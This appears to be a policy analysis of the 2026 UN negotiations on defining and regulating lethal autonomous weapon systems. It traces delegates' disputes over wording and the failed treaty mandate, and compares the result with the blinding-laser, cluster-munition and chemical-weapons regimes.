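An autonomous weapon's radar, computer and launcher may be on separate vehicles, and Russia wanted the characterization to cover that arrangement as well as self-contained devices. Mexico defended the phrase "functionally integrated" because it showed that the parts did not need to be physically joined. Israel worried that the phrase covered too much. It argued that weapons rely on a lot of outside information, and that the sources of that information could end up counting as part of the weapon. India added that many of these components have civilian uses, and wanted an assurance that the text would not hamper peaceful research.

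On the afternoon of 31 August, the Chair replaced "functionally integrated" with components "that operate together". He told delegates that the new phrase had the same meaning and that they would all understand it the same way. Their replies in the United Nations transcript suggest that they still interpreted it in different ways. Pakistan could accept the phrase on the understanding that it covered systems spread across separate units. Bangladesh feared it would create uncertainty about those systems. The United Arab Emirates thought the old phrase was more precise and the new one perhaps broader.

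Aurel Sari, a legal scholar at the University of Exeter, also doubts that the two phrases mean the same thing. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), he gives the example of a military weather station that supplies data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the old wording excluded the station from the weapon system. "Operating together" allows a much looser connection and could include the station.

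### Capability or purpose

The Chair's revision on 31 August also replaced "can identify" with "to identify". Ireland objected that "to" might refer to what a system's makers intended rather than what it could do. The United Kingdom, Russia, Pakistan, the United States and many others also wanted "can" back. Israel and Greece preferred "to", and Israel and India had proposed "designed to" that morning. Israel pointed out that treaties, including the CCW's own protocols, often define weapons by their design.

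China wanted the narrowest definition, which would cover only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". It argued, for example, that a device for lighting up a battlefield or marking targets should not count as a lethal autonomous weapon just because it might, in an extreme case, hit and kill someone.

China's example is reasonable, but a test based on purpose has bigger problems. Armies often use weapons in ways their designers did not plan. The Chair mentioned the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which proved very effective against tanks. Norway added that intent is hard to prove, and that most weapons are not designed specifically to kill people. Under China's wording, a government could keep an armed drone out of the category by calling it an anti-vehicle weapon, even if soldiers regularly used it against people.

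The final text uses "is capable of". Before the report was adopted on 4 September, the Chair read out the understandings on which the group had proceeded. According to the United Nations transcript, he said the group had considered wording based on purpose or primary function and had not adopted it.

### Lethal force

Until the final week, the main sentence of the definition did not mention killing, although "lethal" was in the name of the category. Russia argued that the text therefore covered attacks that damaged only infrastructure, which it considered beyond the group's mandate, and proposed adding "causing death to a person". Norway replied that nobody would then know whether a weapon was in the category until it had been fired.

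The Chair's revision used the phrase "with lethal force". Panama asked what this meant, since IHL does not define it, and pointed out that a civilian attacked by an autonomous weapon might lose a limb but survive. Belgium feared that the phrase would exclude cyber weapons and less-than-lethal weapons. Switzerland asked supporters of the phrase what they wanted to leave out, and suggested saying only "force". The United States had supported "lethal force" but was open to the change. The Chair said he needed to keep "lethal" to get consensus, because some delegations would not accept the paragraph without it.

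The final report uses neither phrase. Its reference to engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life" looks closer to Russia's original request, but the Chair recorded that "is capable of" applies to everything after it, including the manner of engagement. The sentence therefore describes what a weapon can do, so a drone that can kill people still counts when someone uses it to blow up an empty bridge.

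The reference to loss of life probably excludes little beyond devices such as drones that only jam radios, because almost any armed system can kill someone. The delegations that had insisted on lethality therefore got it into the main sentence at very little loss to those that had resisted it.

### One target or a class of targets

The exclusion in paragraph 25(a) is meant to keep ordinary guided weapons out of the category. If a pilot picks out a ship and launches a missile that steers itself towards it, a person has chosen the target. But the June wording also excluded systems whose users had chosen a "group of targets". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned that "group" could be read to mean a class, such as tanks in general. A drone ordered to attack tanks would then fall outside the category, even though the drone selected which tank to hit. Pakistan similarly argued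 that armies usually define groups by their characteristics, so the exclusion would cancel the rule that setting target characteristics does not exclude a system from the category.

Several delegations proposed "group of specific targets", which would have required a person to choose each target. The Chair insisted on "specific group of targets", because the text wouldn't need the word "group" if attackers chose every target individually.

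On 1 September, according to the United Nations transcript, Norway explained how it understood the Chair's phrase. In Norway's view, a vehicle with a particular licence plate is a specific target. "That convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road" is a specific group, because its members are together in one place at one time, even if nobody has singled out each tank. Enemy vehicles in general are not a specific group. Norway also said that three combatants in different parts of the battlefield would not qualify even if a person had chosen each of them, which seems odd.

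The Chair's statement of 4 September supported most of Norway's reading. He said that a specific group was one the attackers had determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they had chosen only a class and left the system to pick targets within it, the system stayed in the category. But he did not say that members of a group had to be close together. If a commander sent a drone to destroy the vehicles of a particular brigade that had scattered across a valley, Norway's test would put the drone in the category, but the Chair's might not.

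### The moment of engagement

A loitering munition is an explosive drone that can circle an area before it attacks. Brazil worried about those that spend hours or days searching for one assigned target. By the time the drone strikes, the target might be parked outside a school. Brazil therefore wanted the exclusion to apply only if people had also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement". The Chair's revision shortened this to "the moment of engagement".

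The June draft excluded a weapon if the attackers chose its target. The revision would have required them to choose the moment as well, making the exclusion harder to meet and leaving more weapons in the category. Türkiye opposed the added condition for this reason, calling it a "narrower exit door". Pakistan supported it for the same reason and considered it the most important improvement in the text. But Nigeria opposed it partly because it thought the new words would broaden the exclusion, and Belgium had a similar concern.

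Some states also objected on practical grounds. Singapore said that nobody launching a missile or torpedo at a moving target can determine the exact moment it will hit. India said the same of cruise missiles. On 1 September China pointed out that passively activated weapons, such as mines, had existed since the First World War. Their operators cannot know when they will go off, so China thought the new condition would bring many non-autonomous weapons into the category.

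The United Kingdom proposed "circumstances" instead of "moment", and Brazil and many others agreed. Singapore replied that attackers cannot determine the circumstances either, because the weather may change or the enemy may do something unexpected. It suggested that attackers "take into account the anticipated circumstances of the attack". Brazil thought this would defeat the purpose of its proposal, because a weapon with an assigned target could still fall outside the category even if its users knew almost nothing about the conditions in which it would strike. The United States proposed "the timing of the attack", which Japan preferred. The Chair's statement of 4 September dealt with the choice of targets but did not mention timing.

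### Applying the characterization

China and the United Kingdom both suggested that a reference to the moment of engagement would bring mines into the category. But the exclusion would not have kept mines out anyway, because a soldier who lays a mine doesn't know who will step on it and so has not determined a specific target. If a simple mine falls outside paragraph 25, it is because the mine explodes under enough weight without identifying or selecting anything. This argument does not apply to a mine that recognizes the sound of a tank.

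South Africa proposed that the definition cover only systems that "positively identify" their targets, which would have excluded simple mines more clearly. Norway objected that this would also exclude autonomous systems that are bad at identifying targets, which most need rules.

A missile defence gun on a ship fits the characterization more easily. In automatic mode it detects an incoming missile and fires without approval, because the crew may have only seconds. The crew has set the criteria but has not chosen the particular missile, and the gun could also kill the pilot of an aircraft, so it seems to be in the category. Czechia wanted to keep air defences and systems that protect vehicles out of the category. Norway saw no harm in including such guns, because the characterization creates no obligations and the guns raise few concerns about human control. A navy might still worry about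 what obligations states will later attach to the category.

Whether a loitering munition counts as an autonomous weapon can depend on its orders. If it is ordered to destroy any tank within twenty kilometres, it counts because it selects the tank itself. If it is ordered to destroy one truck with a known licence plate, a person has selected the target, so under the June wording it would not count, however long it searched. Under the revision of 31 August, it would count unless someone had also determined the moment of engagement.

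The munition's hardware and software could be identical in all these cases. The main sentence describes what a system can do, but the exclusion depends on what people decided before a particular attack. Such an exclusion makes sense in rules on how armies use weapons, but it is much less useful in rules on building or selling them, because an inspector cannot tell from the munition what orders it will receive.

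Sari argues that when sensors and launchers are networked, it may be impossible to say in advance which components make up the weapon system. One drone may spot a vehicle, a computer elsewhere may classify it, and whichever launcher is closest may fire, so the combination can change from one attack to the next. Read literally, the word "capable" could cover any sensor that might contribute to an autonomous attack. States might then have to review the sensor's legality under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires the treaty's parties to review new weapons. He thinks it is unclear whether the drafters intended this.

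An AI system that only recommends targets to an officer is outside the category, because a person selects the target and decides whether to attack. France said that when a human does the targeting instead of the system, the text does not apply but international humanitarian law does. Australia went further, saying it understood that the text was not meant to cover decision-support systems even when they provide information to an autonomous weapon. That is hard to reconcile with Sari's literal reading, under which such software could be one of the components "operating together". If the software sent its choices to an armed drone without an officer in between, the two together would clearly be in the category.

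The exclusion of decision-support systems also depends on how much thought the officer gives to each recommendation. An officer who approves a target every few seconds has formally determined each one, but may add very little to the computer's choice. The Chair did not specify in the statement how much consideration a person must give a target to have "determined" it. As armies rely more on recommendations from AI, this gap could become larger than any the delegates argued over.

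### How much the consensus settled

After the Chair read out his understandings on 4 September, only Türkiye asked to speak. Its delegate put on record that Türkiye considered paragraph 25 descriptive and that it did not prejudge future understandings. She also said that the set of elements created no new legal obligations, and that "must" referred only to obligations each state already had. Türkiye did not want the group's work to become the basis for a legally binding instrument.

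These reservations limit what the words can be used for, but do not dispute the Chair's interpretation of any of them. The Chair's statement is not part of paragraph 25, so a government that later disagrees with him about what counts as a "specific group of targets" can argue that it agreed only to the text.

Sari, writing on EJIL: Talk!, calls the characterization a mixed success and expects the unresolved questions to return in any future negotiations. That assessment is fair, particularly for networks. Still, the text settled more than the early definitions suggested it would. In 2018 China's criteria excluded every weapon in service. By 2026 China had joined a consensus on a characterization that covers a drone sent to hunt for tanks, even though the group had rejected China's proposals about purpose. It is hard to know how much of a concession this was, because the characterization was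 provisional and had no legal consequences.

The wording was also acceptable to many who wanted a treaty. In August the ICRC (2026) had called the draft characterization workable and said that states must not narrow it. States then added the reference to loss of life, but Human Rights Watch still considered the adopted text a sufficient foundation for negotiations (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). Russia had obtained a reference to killing and joined the consensus in September, but opposed a negotiating mandate at the review conference in November. By then, disagreement over the definition was not the main obstacle to a treaty.

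If negotiations begin, states will probably find it easier to narrow the category than to widen it. Norway accepted paragraph 25 partly because it was open to revision, but warned that "once a ceiling has been set it is hard to change".

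## Autonomous weapons: tiers of rules and the missing treaty mandate

After agreeing on which weapons count as autonomous, governments still had to decide what to do about them. Many favoured a two-tier approach, which bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. The GGE built its text around this idea and adopted a weakened version by consensus on 4 September 2026. Eleven weeks later, the CCW's parties failed to agree to negotiate a treaty.

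### Which weapons to ban

The two-tier approach suits the CCW, whose full title refers to "Prohibitions or Restrictions" on the use of certain weapons. The ICRC recommended a version of it in 2021, with bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, and limits on all others. Not all of the CCW's parties appeared to welcome the two tiers when they met in September 2026 to prepare for their review conference. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, France, New Zealand, Mexico, Panama and Peru spoke in favour of combining bans with regulation, but Russia said that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions. Spain nevertheless told the same meeting that many delegations had made the two tiers a priority from the beginning and that everyone had eventually welcomed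 them.

Supporters also disagreed about which weapons to ban. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with IHL. It also prohibited using any autonomous weapon when nobody could anticipate and limit the effects of the attack. Armies could use other autonomous weapons as long as they kept them under human control and took the listed precautions. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that these prohibitions largely repeated existing law.

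A ban on weapons that can never be used lawfully causes few boundary disputes, because it names no type of weapon. It also takes few weapons out of service. A drone that finds vehicles by their heat, for example, escapes the ban if an army's lawyers conclude that soldiers could use it lawfully somewhere, such as in an empty desert. Governments rarely admit that their own weapons are illegal, so each can support the ban believing that it applies to other countries' weapons.

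### A text in separate sections

The December draft had five sections, called "boxes". They covered the characterization of autonomous weapons, the general application of international humanitarian law, prohibitions and human control, precautions over a weapon's life cycle (such as legal reviews and testing), and accountability. Delegates could therefore discuss testing before they had agreed on what an autonomous weapon was.

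They could not finalize an agreement on testing separately, though, because no part of the text was final until all of it was agreed. On 3 September 2026 the Chair sent four paragraphs on legal compliance and human control to an informal evening meeting, while delegates were to go through most of the others one at a time. According to the United Nations transcript, he kept those four together because many delegations had told him they were a package. Switzerland warned that any further deletion could jeopardize the whole text.

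Treating the paragraphs as a package allowed some trading. Norway disliked a proposal to change "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". But another United Nations transcript shows that it told the group it would consider the change if the neighbouring paragraphs still described what human control involved. This was issue linkage on a very small scale, since both halves of the trade concerned the same weapons.

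Dividing the text also made it easier to cut, because a state could block a paragraph it objected to and keep the rest. One paragraph of the December draft told states to refrain from manufacturing, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The Chair removed this paragraph on 3 September. He explained that some delegations would not accept "shall", because it implied treaty language, and that "should" might weaken obligations states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the loss, and Armenia wanted the text to deal with transfers, but none of the three rejected the text for that reason.

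### What the text lost

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the July 2026 draft report, and delegations described the final report at the preparatory meeting a week after its adoption. The table compares both reports with the December draft.

| Provision | December 2025 | July 2026 | Final report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of people | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "human judgement and control" | "control and human judgment" |
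| Restricting use to military objects | Included | Removed | Absent |
| Ban on use when nobody can anticipate and limit the effects | Included | Included | Missing, according to Brazil |
| Manufacture, stockpiling and transfer | Included | Included | Removed |
| Predictability, reliability and traceability | Not mentioned by name | Included | Missing, according to Brazil |

Brazil said that predictability, reliability and traceability had appeared in every earlier version. The December draft does not use those words, so delegates must have added or restored them in 2026 before removing them again. During the final week, the Chair acknowledged that the terms were a problem for some delegations and essential for others. The United Nations transcript shows that he asked both sides to seek a compromise instead of arguing over whether to delete the paragraph, but delegates still removed the terms.

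France listed further gaps, including legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, and the details of testing. The December draft had touched on all of these. Panama and Cuba regretted the loss of ethical considerations. According to the United Nations, Türkiye was still recording how it understood a paragraph on mission parameters on the afternoon of 4 September, so delegates may have cut or weakened that paragraph only hours before adopting the report.

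That would fit Austria's complaint at the preparatory meeting that "a few delegations" had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, to a text the group had worked on for three years. Austria did not name the delegations, but Løvold blames the United States and Russia. Austria still called the result a solid basis for negotiations.

France and Spain thought the final report kept the two tiers, while Cuba regretted that it did not. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a tier. The report kept some prohibitions, but if they only restate existing law, the tier of banned weapons includes none that were legal before.

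### Control without "human"

The change in word order to "control and human judgment" took up a surprising amount of time. "Human" describes both nouns in the older phrase but might describe only "judgment" in the newer one.

Israel supported the change because it thought the old phrase implied that people had to control a weapon throughout its operation. It argued that they could exercise judgment earlier, when designing the weapon, programming its limits and deciding to activate it. Pakistan replied that "control" by itself suggested that a machine could control itself. Human Rights Watch (2026) also wanted "human" attached to both words.

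Ireland proposed adding that people must remain able to act on their judgment while the weapon is operating. Singapore objected that this was impossible for air defences, which may have only seconds to respond. Norway did not think Ireland's wording required constant control. It argued that if the law obliges a commander to reconsider an attack, the commander must have some way of applying the new decision to the weapon.

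This difference could matter a great deal in practice. Suppose a commander sends a drone to spend six hours searching a valley for armoured vehicles, and refugees start crossing it in the second hour. On Norway's view, the commander needs to be able to recall or redirect the drone, while on Israel's, limits set before the launch might be enough.

Delegates also disagreed about the list of precautions, such as limits on the duration and area of an attack. The ICRC said that armies had to take all of them, although the details would vary. Israel regarded them as examples and wanted to introduce them with "can include, where appropriate". Norway praised the Chair's wording as "quite clever" because it made the precautions neither mandatory nor optional. This constructive ambiguity will probably last until someone has to decide whether an army broke a rule by skipping a precaution.

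The Chair's suggestions that week also left out one of the more concrete precautions, a limit on the number of attacks a weapon could carry out on its own. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked for the limit to be restored. Norway described it as a practical way to keep a weapon's actions in line with its commanders' intentions, since they would have to reauthorize the weapon after a certain number of attacks.

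### Weapons that target people

The ICRC's main objection was that the text did not prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people. The December draft would at least have discouraged their use by saying that states should restrict autonomous weapons to military objects, but that restriction was no longer in the text by July.

In its working paper, the ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons that target people would not pose a serious risk of violating international humanitarian law. A soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target, and a machine may not recognize this. The ICRC also worried that police would start using these weapons and armed groups would acquire them. It therefore proposed banning autonomous weapons that react to a person's "presence, proximity or contact", or whose target profile represents people.

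It also proposed restoring the other limit by restricting targets to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles and warships. Armies can lawfully attack some other objects when the enemy is using them, but the status of those objects can change quickly. The ICRC gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then goes back to carrying civilians before the weapon strikes.

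A ban on targeting people would have been much more specific than the prohibitions in the draft, but it would also have created boundary cases. It would clearly cover a drone that looks for men with rifles, but not one that looks for tanks, although the tank's crew would probably die. A drone that looks for motorcycles is harder to place, because it detects a vehicle but the attacker probably wants to kill the rider. The proposed restriction to military objectives would rule out motorcycles as targets, since they are not military by nature. The ICRC's two proposals therefore work better together than either would alone.

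During the final week, the ICRC again asked for the restriction to military objectives but did not get it. Despite the draft's gaps, the ICRC had urged states in its August paper to adopt it and start negotiating a treaty in 2027. It evidently thought it had a better chance of filling those gaps in treaty negotiations than in another round of expert talks.

### The November review conference

Support for negotiations had grown quickly. Moyes (2025) reported in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* that 42 states had declared the GGE's draft ready to negotiate. They included France, Germany and 12 other NATO members, but not the United Kingdom. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 such states, including 66 of the CCW's 128 parties. On 29 October, the UN General Assembly's First Committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW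 to "advance to negotiations". Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed the fastest timetable, with 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador, who chaired the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, ending with a draft protocol. Peru had told the preparatory meeting that it wanted a mandate bold enough to make progress but balanced enough to win broad support.

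The larger European powers had been more cautious at that meeting. France said the mandate could be for negotiations, but recognized that views differed and offered to work towards a mandate everyone could accept. Germany hoped to advance work on "a meaningful instrument" and did not say it had to be binding. Britain wanted a way forward that would preserve the consensus reached in September, and did not call for treaty negotiations.

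The United States proposed five more years of expert work on a non-binding instrument. Edwards (2026) summarizes its reasons in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. The United States argued that states could adopt and update non-binding rules more quickly, and that a treaty would create separate legal regimes because it would bind only the states that ratified it. It also said that nobody had established that autonomous weapons were inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomy could reduce the risk to civilians. The argument about updating is partly convincing, because military technology is changing quickly, but it is hard to reconcile with a request for five more years. Russia held that existing law was sufficient and that each state should choose its own forms of human control.

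The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over observers' rights, Arete News reported in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia blocked the agenda. By Thursday evening, the main parts of Peru's proposal were in square brackets, which mark words that delegates have not agreed on. On Friday a new draft offered a "framework protocol", but Løvold writes that nobody seemed to know what that was.

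In the early hours of Saturday, delegates replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropped the words "prohibitions and restrictions", which Russia had reportedly objected to. The phrase comes almost directly from the convention's title. Without it, the mandate no longer required the instrument to have two tiers or to prohibit anything.

The conference gave the GGE two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Jurist reports that states will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate.

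The Swiss have a point, because the previous mandate covered only "elements of an instrument". Løvold's claim that the United States and Russia got what they had sought is slightly overstated, since the United States had asked for five years and a text that would definitely be non-binding, and got neither. But both countries can still block a binding protocol in 2028.

### Why there was no treaty mandate

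Unclear categories do not seem to have been the main obstacle, because resistance continued after states agreed on the characterization. The United States praised it at the preparatory meeting as flexible and clear, but still opposed a treaty two months later. The words that Russia reportedly rejected on the last night concerned the purpose of the talks, not which weapons they covered. Earlier disputes over the definition may still have delayed the negotiations by years, although states that did not want a treaty had little reason to settle them quickly.

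States still disagreed about which weapons belonged in the banned group. This is also a dispute about categories, but better drafting would not have resolved it. The ICRC's proposal was fairly precise, which would have made it easier for a government to see which of its weapons would be banned.

Opposed interests better explain the missing treaty mandate. No state has a veto in the First Committee, yet the United States and Russia still voted against negotiations there, which is evidence that they opposed the aim itself, whatever the procedure. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* suggests a motive when it says that few states are prepared to ban capabilities they increasingly see as the future of warfare. Governments may also sincerely believe autonomous weapons will spare civilians, and public statements cannot show how much each motive matters.

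Negotiating autonomous weapons separately probably made these interests harder to overcome. In November the states that wanted a treaty kept offering Russia weaker wording because they had little else to offer. A wider negotiation might have included something Russia wanted enough to accept limits on its weapons, although it is hard to say what that would have been in 2026.

A few states could not have blocked a mandate under majority voting. Løvold reports that earlier in the week a clear majority had backed a binding protocol by 2028. The consensus rule was therefore necessary for this outcome, but it cannot explain it alone, since the GGE had adopted its report under the same rule. Delegates reached consensus in both September and November by cutting what the objectors would not accept. These cuts still left a report in September, but in November they removed treaty negotiations, which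 were the main point of the proposal.

The best explanation for the missing mandate is that a few powerful states opposed a treaty and the consensus rule let them block negotiations. But removing the rule might not help much. Singapore told the preparatory meeting that a binding instrument would hardly be effective if the states with significant capabilities stayed out. Panama was more willing to take that risk and suggested exploring Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference to consider a new protocol.

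### An agreement that bound no one

A sceptic could argue that September's agreement is weak evidence for the value of clear categories, because states gave up nothing by accepting them. There is good evidence for this objection. France reminded the group on 3 September that the text was not a treaty, and Portugal argued that this allowed delegations to be more flexible. Türkiye denied that the text created new obligations and refused to acknowledge that it reflected settled customary law, which can bind states that have not signed a particular treaty.

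States seem to have treated the text as a possible draft of future law, which made them concede less than Portugal had hoped. Delegates spent their last week arguing over the position of the word "human", which they would have had no reason to do if the text had no consequences. Türkiye's long list of reservations also suggests that the wording mattered, because a government enters such reservations only if it expects others to use the words against it later.

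The new mandate could make this problem worse. States will write the instrument first and decide afterwards whether it binds them, so a cautious government has to examine every sentence as though it might become law. The Chair had already removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer from a non-binding text because "shall" sounded too much like a treaty. In 2027 and 2028 the GGE will draft a text that could become a treaty, and any state can still object to a paragraph.

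## Blinding lasers, cluster munitions and chemical weapons: categories that became law

Governments have written categories of weapon into binding law before, several times through the CCW. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers defines the weapon by what it was designed to do. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions defines its category by numbers and technical features, while the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention relies mainly on a chemical's intended use.

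### Lasers designed to blind

Armies use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disrupt sensors, and some of these can damage the eyes of anyone who looks into them. The United States at first opposed a ban on blinding lasers for this reason. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* reports that Michael Matheson, an American delegate, told a preparatory meeting in January 1995 that the difficulties for "the legitimate use of laser technology on the battlefield" outweighed any humanitarian benefit. Nine months later, the CCW's review conference in Vienna adopted a ban by consensus.

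The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Legal Tools Database, 1995) prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause "permanent blindness to unenhanced vision". It also prohibits transferring them to anyone, but does not forbid states from developing or stockpiling them.

The words "specifically designed" exclude a rangefinder that happens to blind a soldier, because its purpose is to measure distance. Article 3 confirms that the ban does not cover blinding as a side effect of legitimate laser use. The blindness must also be permanent, so a laser that dazzles people for a few minutes is not covered. "Unenhanced vision" means the naked eye or an eye with corrective lenses. Read literally, the ban therefore does not apply to a laser designed to blind only people who are looking through binoculars or a telescopic gunsight.

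The drafters did close one obvious gap. A manufacturer cannot make a blinding weapon legal by adding a rangefinder, because the ban covers weapons that have blinding as their "sole combat function" or as "one of their combat functions". China's proposal in the autonomous weapons talks had no such safeguard, since it would have covered only systems designed "primarily" to kill.

Still, the protocol could ban one laser and permit another with the same power and wavelength because of what their makers wrote in the design documents. It partly compensates for this by regulating the lasers it permits. Article 2 requires armies to take "all feasible precautions", including training their soldiers, to avoid permanently blinding people with any laser system.

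The narrow category was acceptable under the consensus rule because it met Matheson's objection. The United States could keep its rangefinders, target designators and sensor-disabling lasers. By September 1995 the Pentagon had already adopted a policy against using lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, so the protocol required it to give up little that it still wanted.

Narrow wording was probably not enough by itself, though. The same conference also tried to strengthen the CCW's rules on landmines. According to lagen.nu, a Swedish legal database, states adopted the laser protocol on 13 October 1995, but the same governments, working under the same rule, needed two more sessions to agree on mines on 3 May 1996. Armies already relied on millions of mines, whereas hardly any had blinding lasers in service. A category is much easier to ban when it covers only weapons that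 nobody depends on.

### Cluster munitions by number and weight

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Many submunitions fail to explode on landing and can kill civilians years later. After negotiations on cluster munitions under the CCW made slow progress, Norway began the Oslo process in 2007, a separate set of talks among governments that wanted a ban.

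Those governments initially left the category open. At Wellington in February 2008, they undertook to negotiate a ban on "cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm to civilians", as recorded in a United Nations document. A government could easily believe that its own munitions did not cause unacceptable harm. The final conference, in Dublin in May 2008, replaced this standard with a rule.

Article 1 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions commits each party "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer cluster munitions. Article 2 defines a cluster munition as a conventional weapon "designed to disperse or release explosive submunitions", and sets a limit of 20 kilograms on the weight of each submunition. The definition excludes munitions that release flares, smoke or chaff, and those meant only for air defence or for producing electrical or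 electronic effects.

The most disputed exclusion was for weapons with a few large submunitions that search for their own targets. A munition must have all five features in the table to be excluded. The SMArt 155 is a German artillery shell that releases two submunitions, each of which searches for a vehicle below. The M483A1 is an older American shell of the same calibre.

| Required feature | SMArt 155 | M483A1 |
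|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten explosive submunitions | Yes, it has 2 | No, it has 88 |
| Each weighs more than 4 kilograms | Yes | No, about 0.2 kilograms |
| Each detects and engages a single target | Yes, using infrared and radar sensors | No |
| Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism | Yes | No |
| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | Yes | No |

The SMArt 155 is therefore legal under the convention and the M483A1 is banned. The exclusion benefited the manufacturers as well as Germany, which had the SMArt shell, and France and Sweden, which had a similar one called BONUS. Rheinmetall, one of the companies behind SMArt, reproduces the exclusion criteria in *Convention on cluster munitions*.

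The United States had a comparable weapon, the CBU-105 bomb, whose warheads also search for individual vehicles and can destroy or disable themselves. But each bomb releases forty warheads, so it fails the test's limit of ten. A limit of fifty would have removed that obstacle. The United States had no vote on the number because it had stayed out of the Oslo process.

Some participants had to give up weapons they had hoped to keep. Britain owned artillery shells that each held 49 M85 bomblets, which have a self-destruct mechanism, and had argued that these were acceptable. But after Israel used M85s in Lebanon in 2006, clearance teams found many more unexploded ones than tests had suggested. This was a good reason to require several physical features at once instead of setting a maximum failure rate. Inspectors can count and weigh submunitions, but they can learn the failure rate in combat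 only after someone has used the weapon.

A SMArt submunition is exempt from the cluster munitions ban partly because it finds and attacks a target by itself, and the same ability could bring it into the GGE's category of autonomous weapons.

### The failed protocol of 2011

The largest owners of cluster munitions, including the United States, Russia and China, did not join the 2008 convention. They all belonged to the CCW, so it was the obvious place to seek an agreement that included them. CCW members had already negotiated for nearly seven weeks in 2008 without agreeing on a text, and they kept trying for another three years.

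Negotiators had little difficulty describing the weapon. A draft protocol from the United Nations (2010) defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition designed to disperse or release explosive submunitions, and sets the limit for each submunition at 20 kilograms. This is almost the same as the Dublin definition. The draft protocol "shall not apply to the munitions described in technical annex A", which contains the exclusions.

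States disagreed about what to forbid within the category. The draft considered at the review conference in November 2011 would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. States could have kept newer ones that met certain technical requirements, and could have delayed giving up many of the rest for up to twelve years. The United States argued that this would remove many weapons belonging to countries that would never sign the Dublin convention. About fifty states, most of them already committed to that stricter treaty, rejected the text because they thought it would make the remaining weapons look legitimate. The talks required consensus, so they ended without an agreement.

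This time the consensus rule let supporters of a stronger ban block a weaker one. It is hard to say whether they were right. They protected the principle that the whole class of weapon is unacceptable, but the protocol they blocked would have required some major military powers to destroy old stocks, and nothing has required that of them since.

Dividing the weapons by age made it possible to draft a partial deal. But the deal was easy to attack, because a bomblet made in 1981 does not necessarily fail less often than one made in 1979, and everyone could see that the cutoff followed what the large owners were willing to give up.

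### Lithuania leaves

A clear category does not keep states in a treaty when they change their minds about the weapon. Lithuania's parliament voted on 18 July 2024 to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. Militarnyi's *Lithuania Withdraws from Cluster Munitions Ban, Citing Security Concerns* reports that officials cited Russia's use of these weapons and the need for every available means of defence.

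The ICRC's *Reneging on cluster munitions ban endangers civilian lives and erodes IHL* called Lithuania's withdrawal from the Convention on Cluster Munitions unprecedented. More than 110 states remained bound by the convention, and its parties had destroyed over a million stockpiled cluster munitions. Many had tried to persuade Lithuania to reconsider, according to the convention's *Statement of the 13MSP Presidency on Lithuania’s effective withdrawal* (2025).

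Lithuania's estimate of the threat from Russia had changed, and no redrafting of Article 2 would have met that concern. It did not claim that the definition's weight limit was obsolete or that its exclusions were unfair. The five criteria had held up fairly well through seventeen years of new technology.

### A ban on purposes, with lists attached

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention had a harder problem than those in Dublin, because industry needs many chemicals that can kill people. Germany used chlorine as a weapon in the First World War, and factories use it today to make plastics and treat water. A treaty could not reasonably ban chlorine, but ignoring it would leave out one of the oldest chemical weapons.

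The convention's solution is called the general-purpose criterion. Article II, as published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, counts all toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Toxic chemicals are those that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through their action on life processes, "regardless of their origin or of their method of production".

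The Chemical Weapons Convention lists the permitted purposes for toxic chemicals and prohibits all others, as OPCW's *What Is A Chemical Weapon?* explains. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. A canister of chlorine that is legal at a waterworks is therefore illegal in a bomb. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* applies this rule to the investigation of a suspected chlorine attack on the Syrian town of Douma in 2018, and concludes that chlorine is a chemical weapon whenever someone deliberately releases it to harm people.

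Intentions are hard to check, so the Chemical Weapons Convention adds a test based on physical evidence. The "types and quantities" of a chemical must be consistent with the claimed purpose. A laboratory that says it is testing gas masks may need a few grams of a nerve agent, but it could not justify several tonnes.

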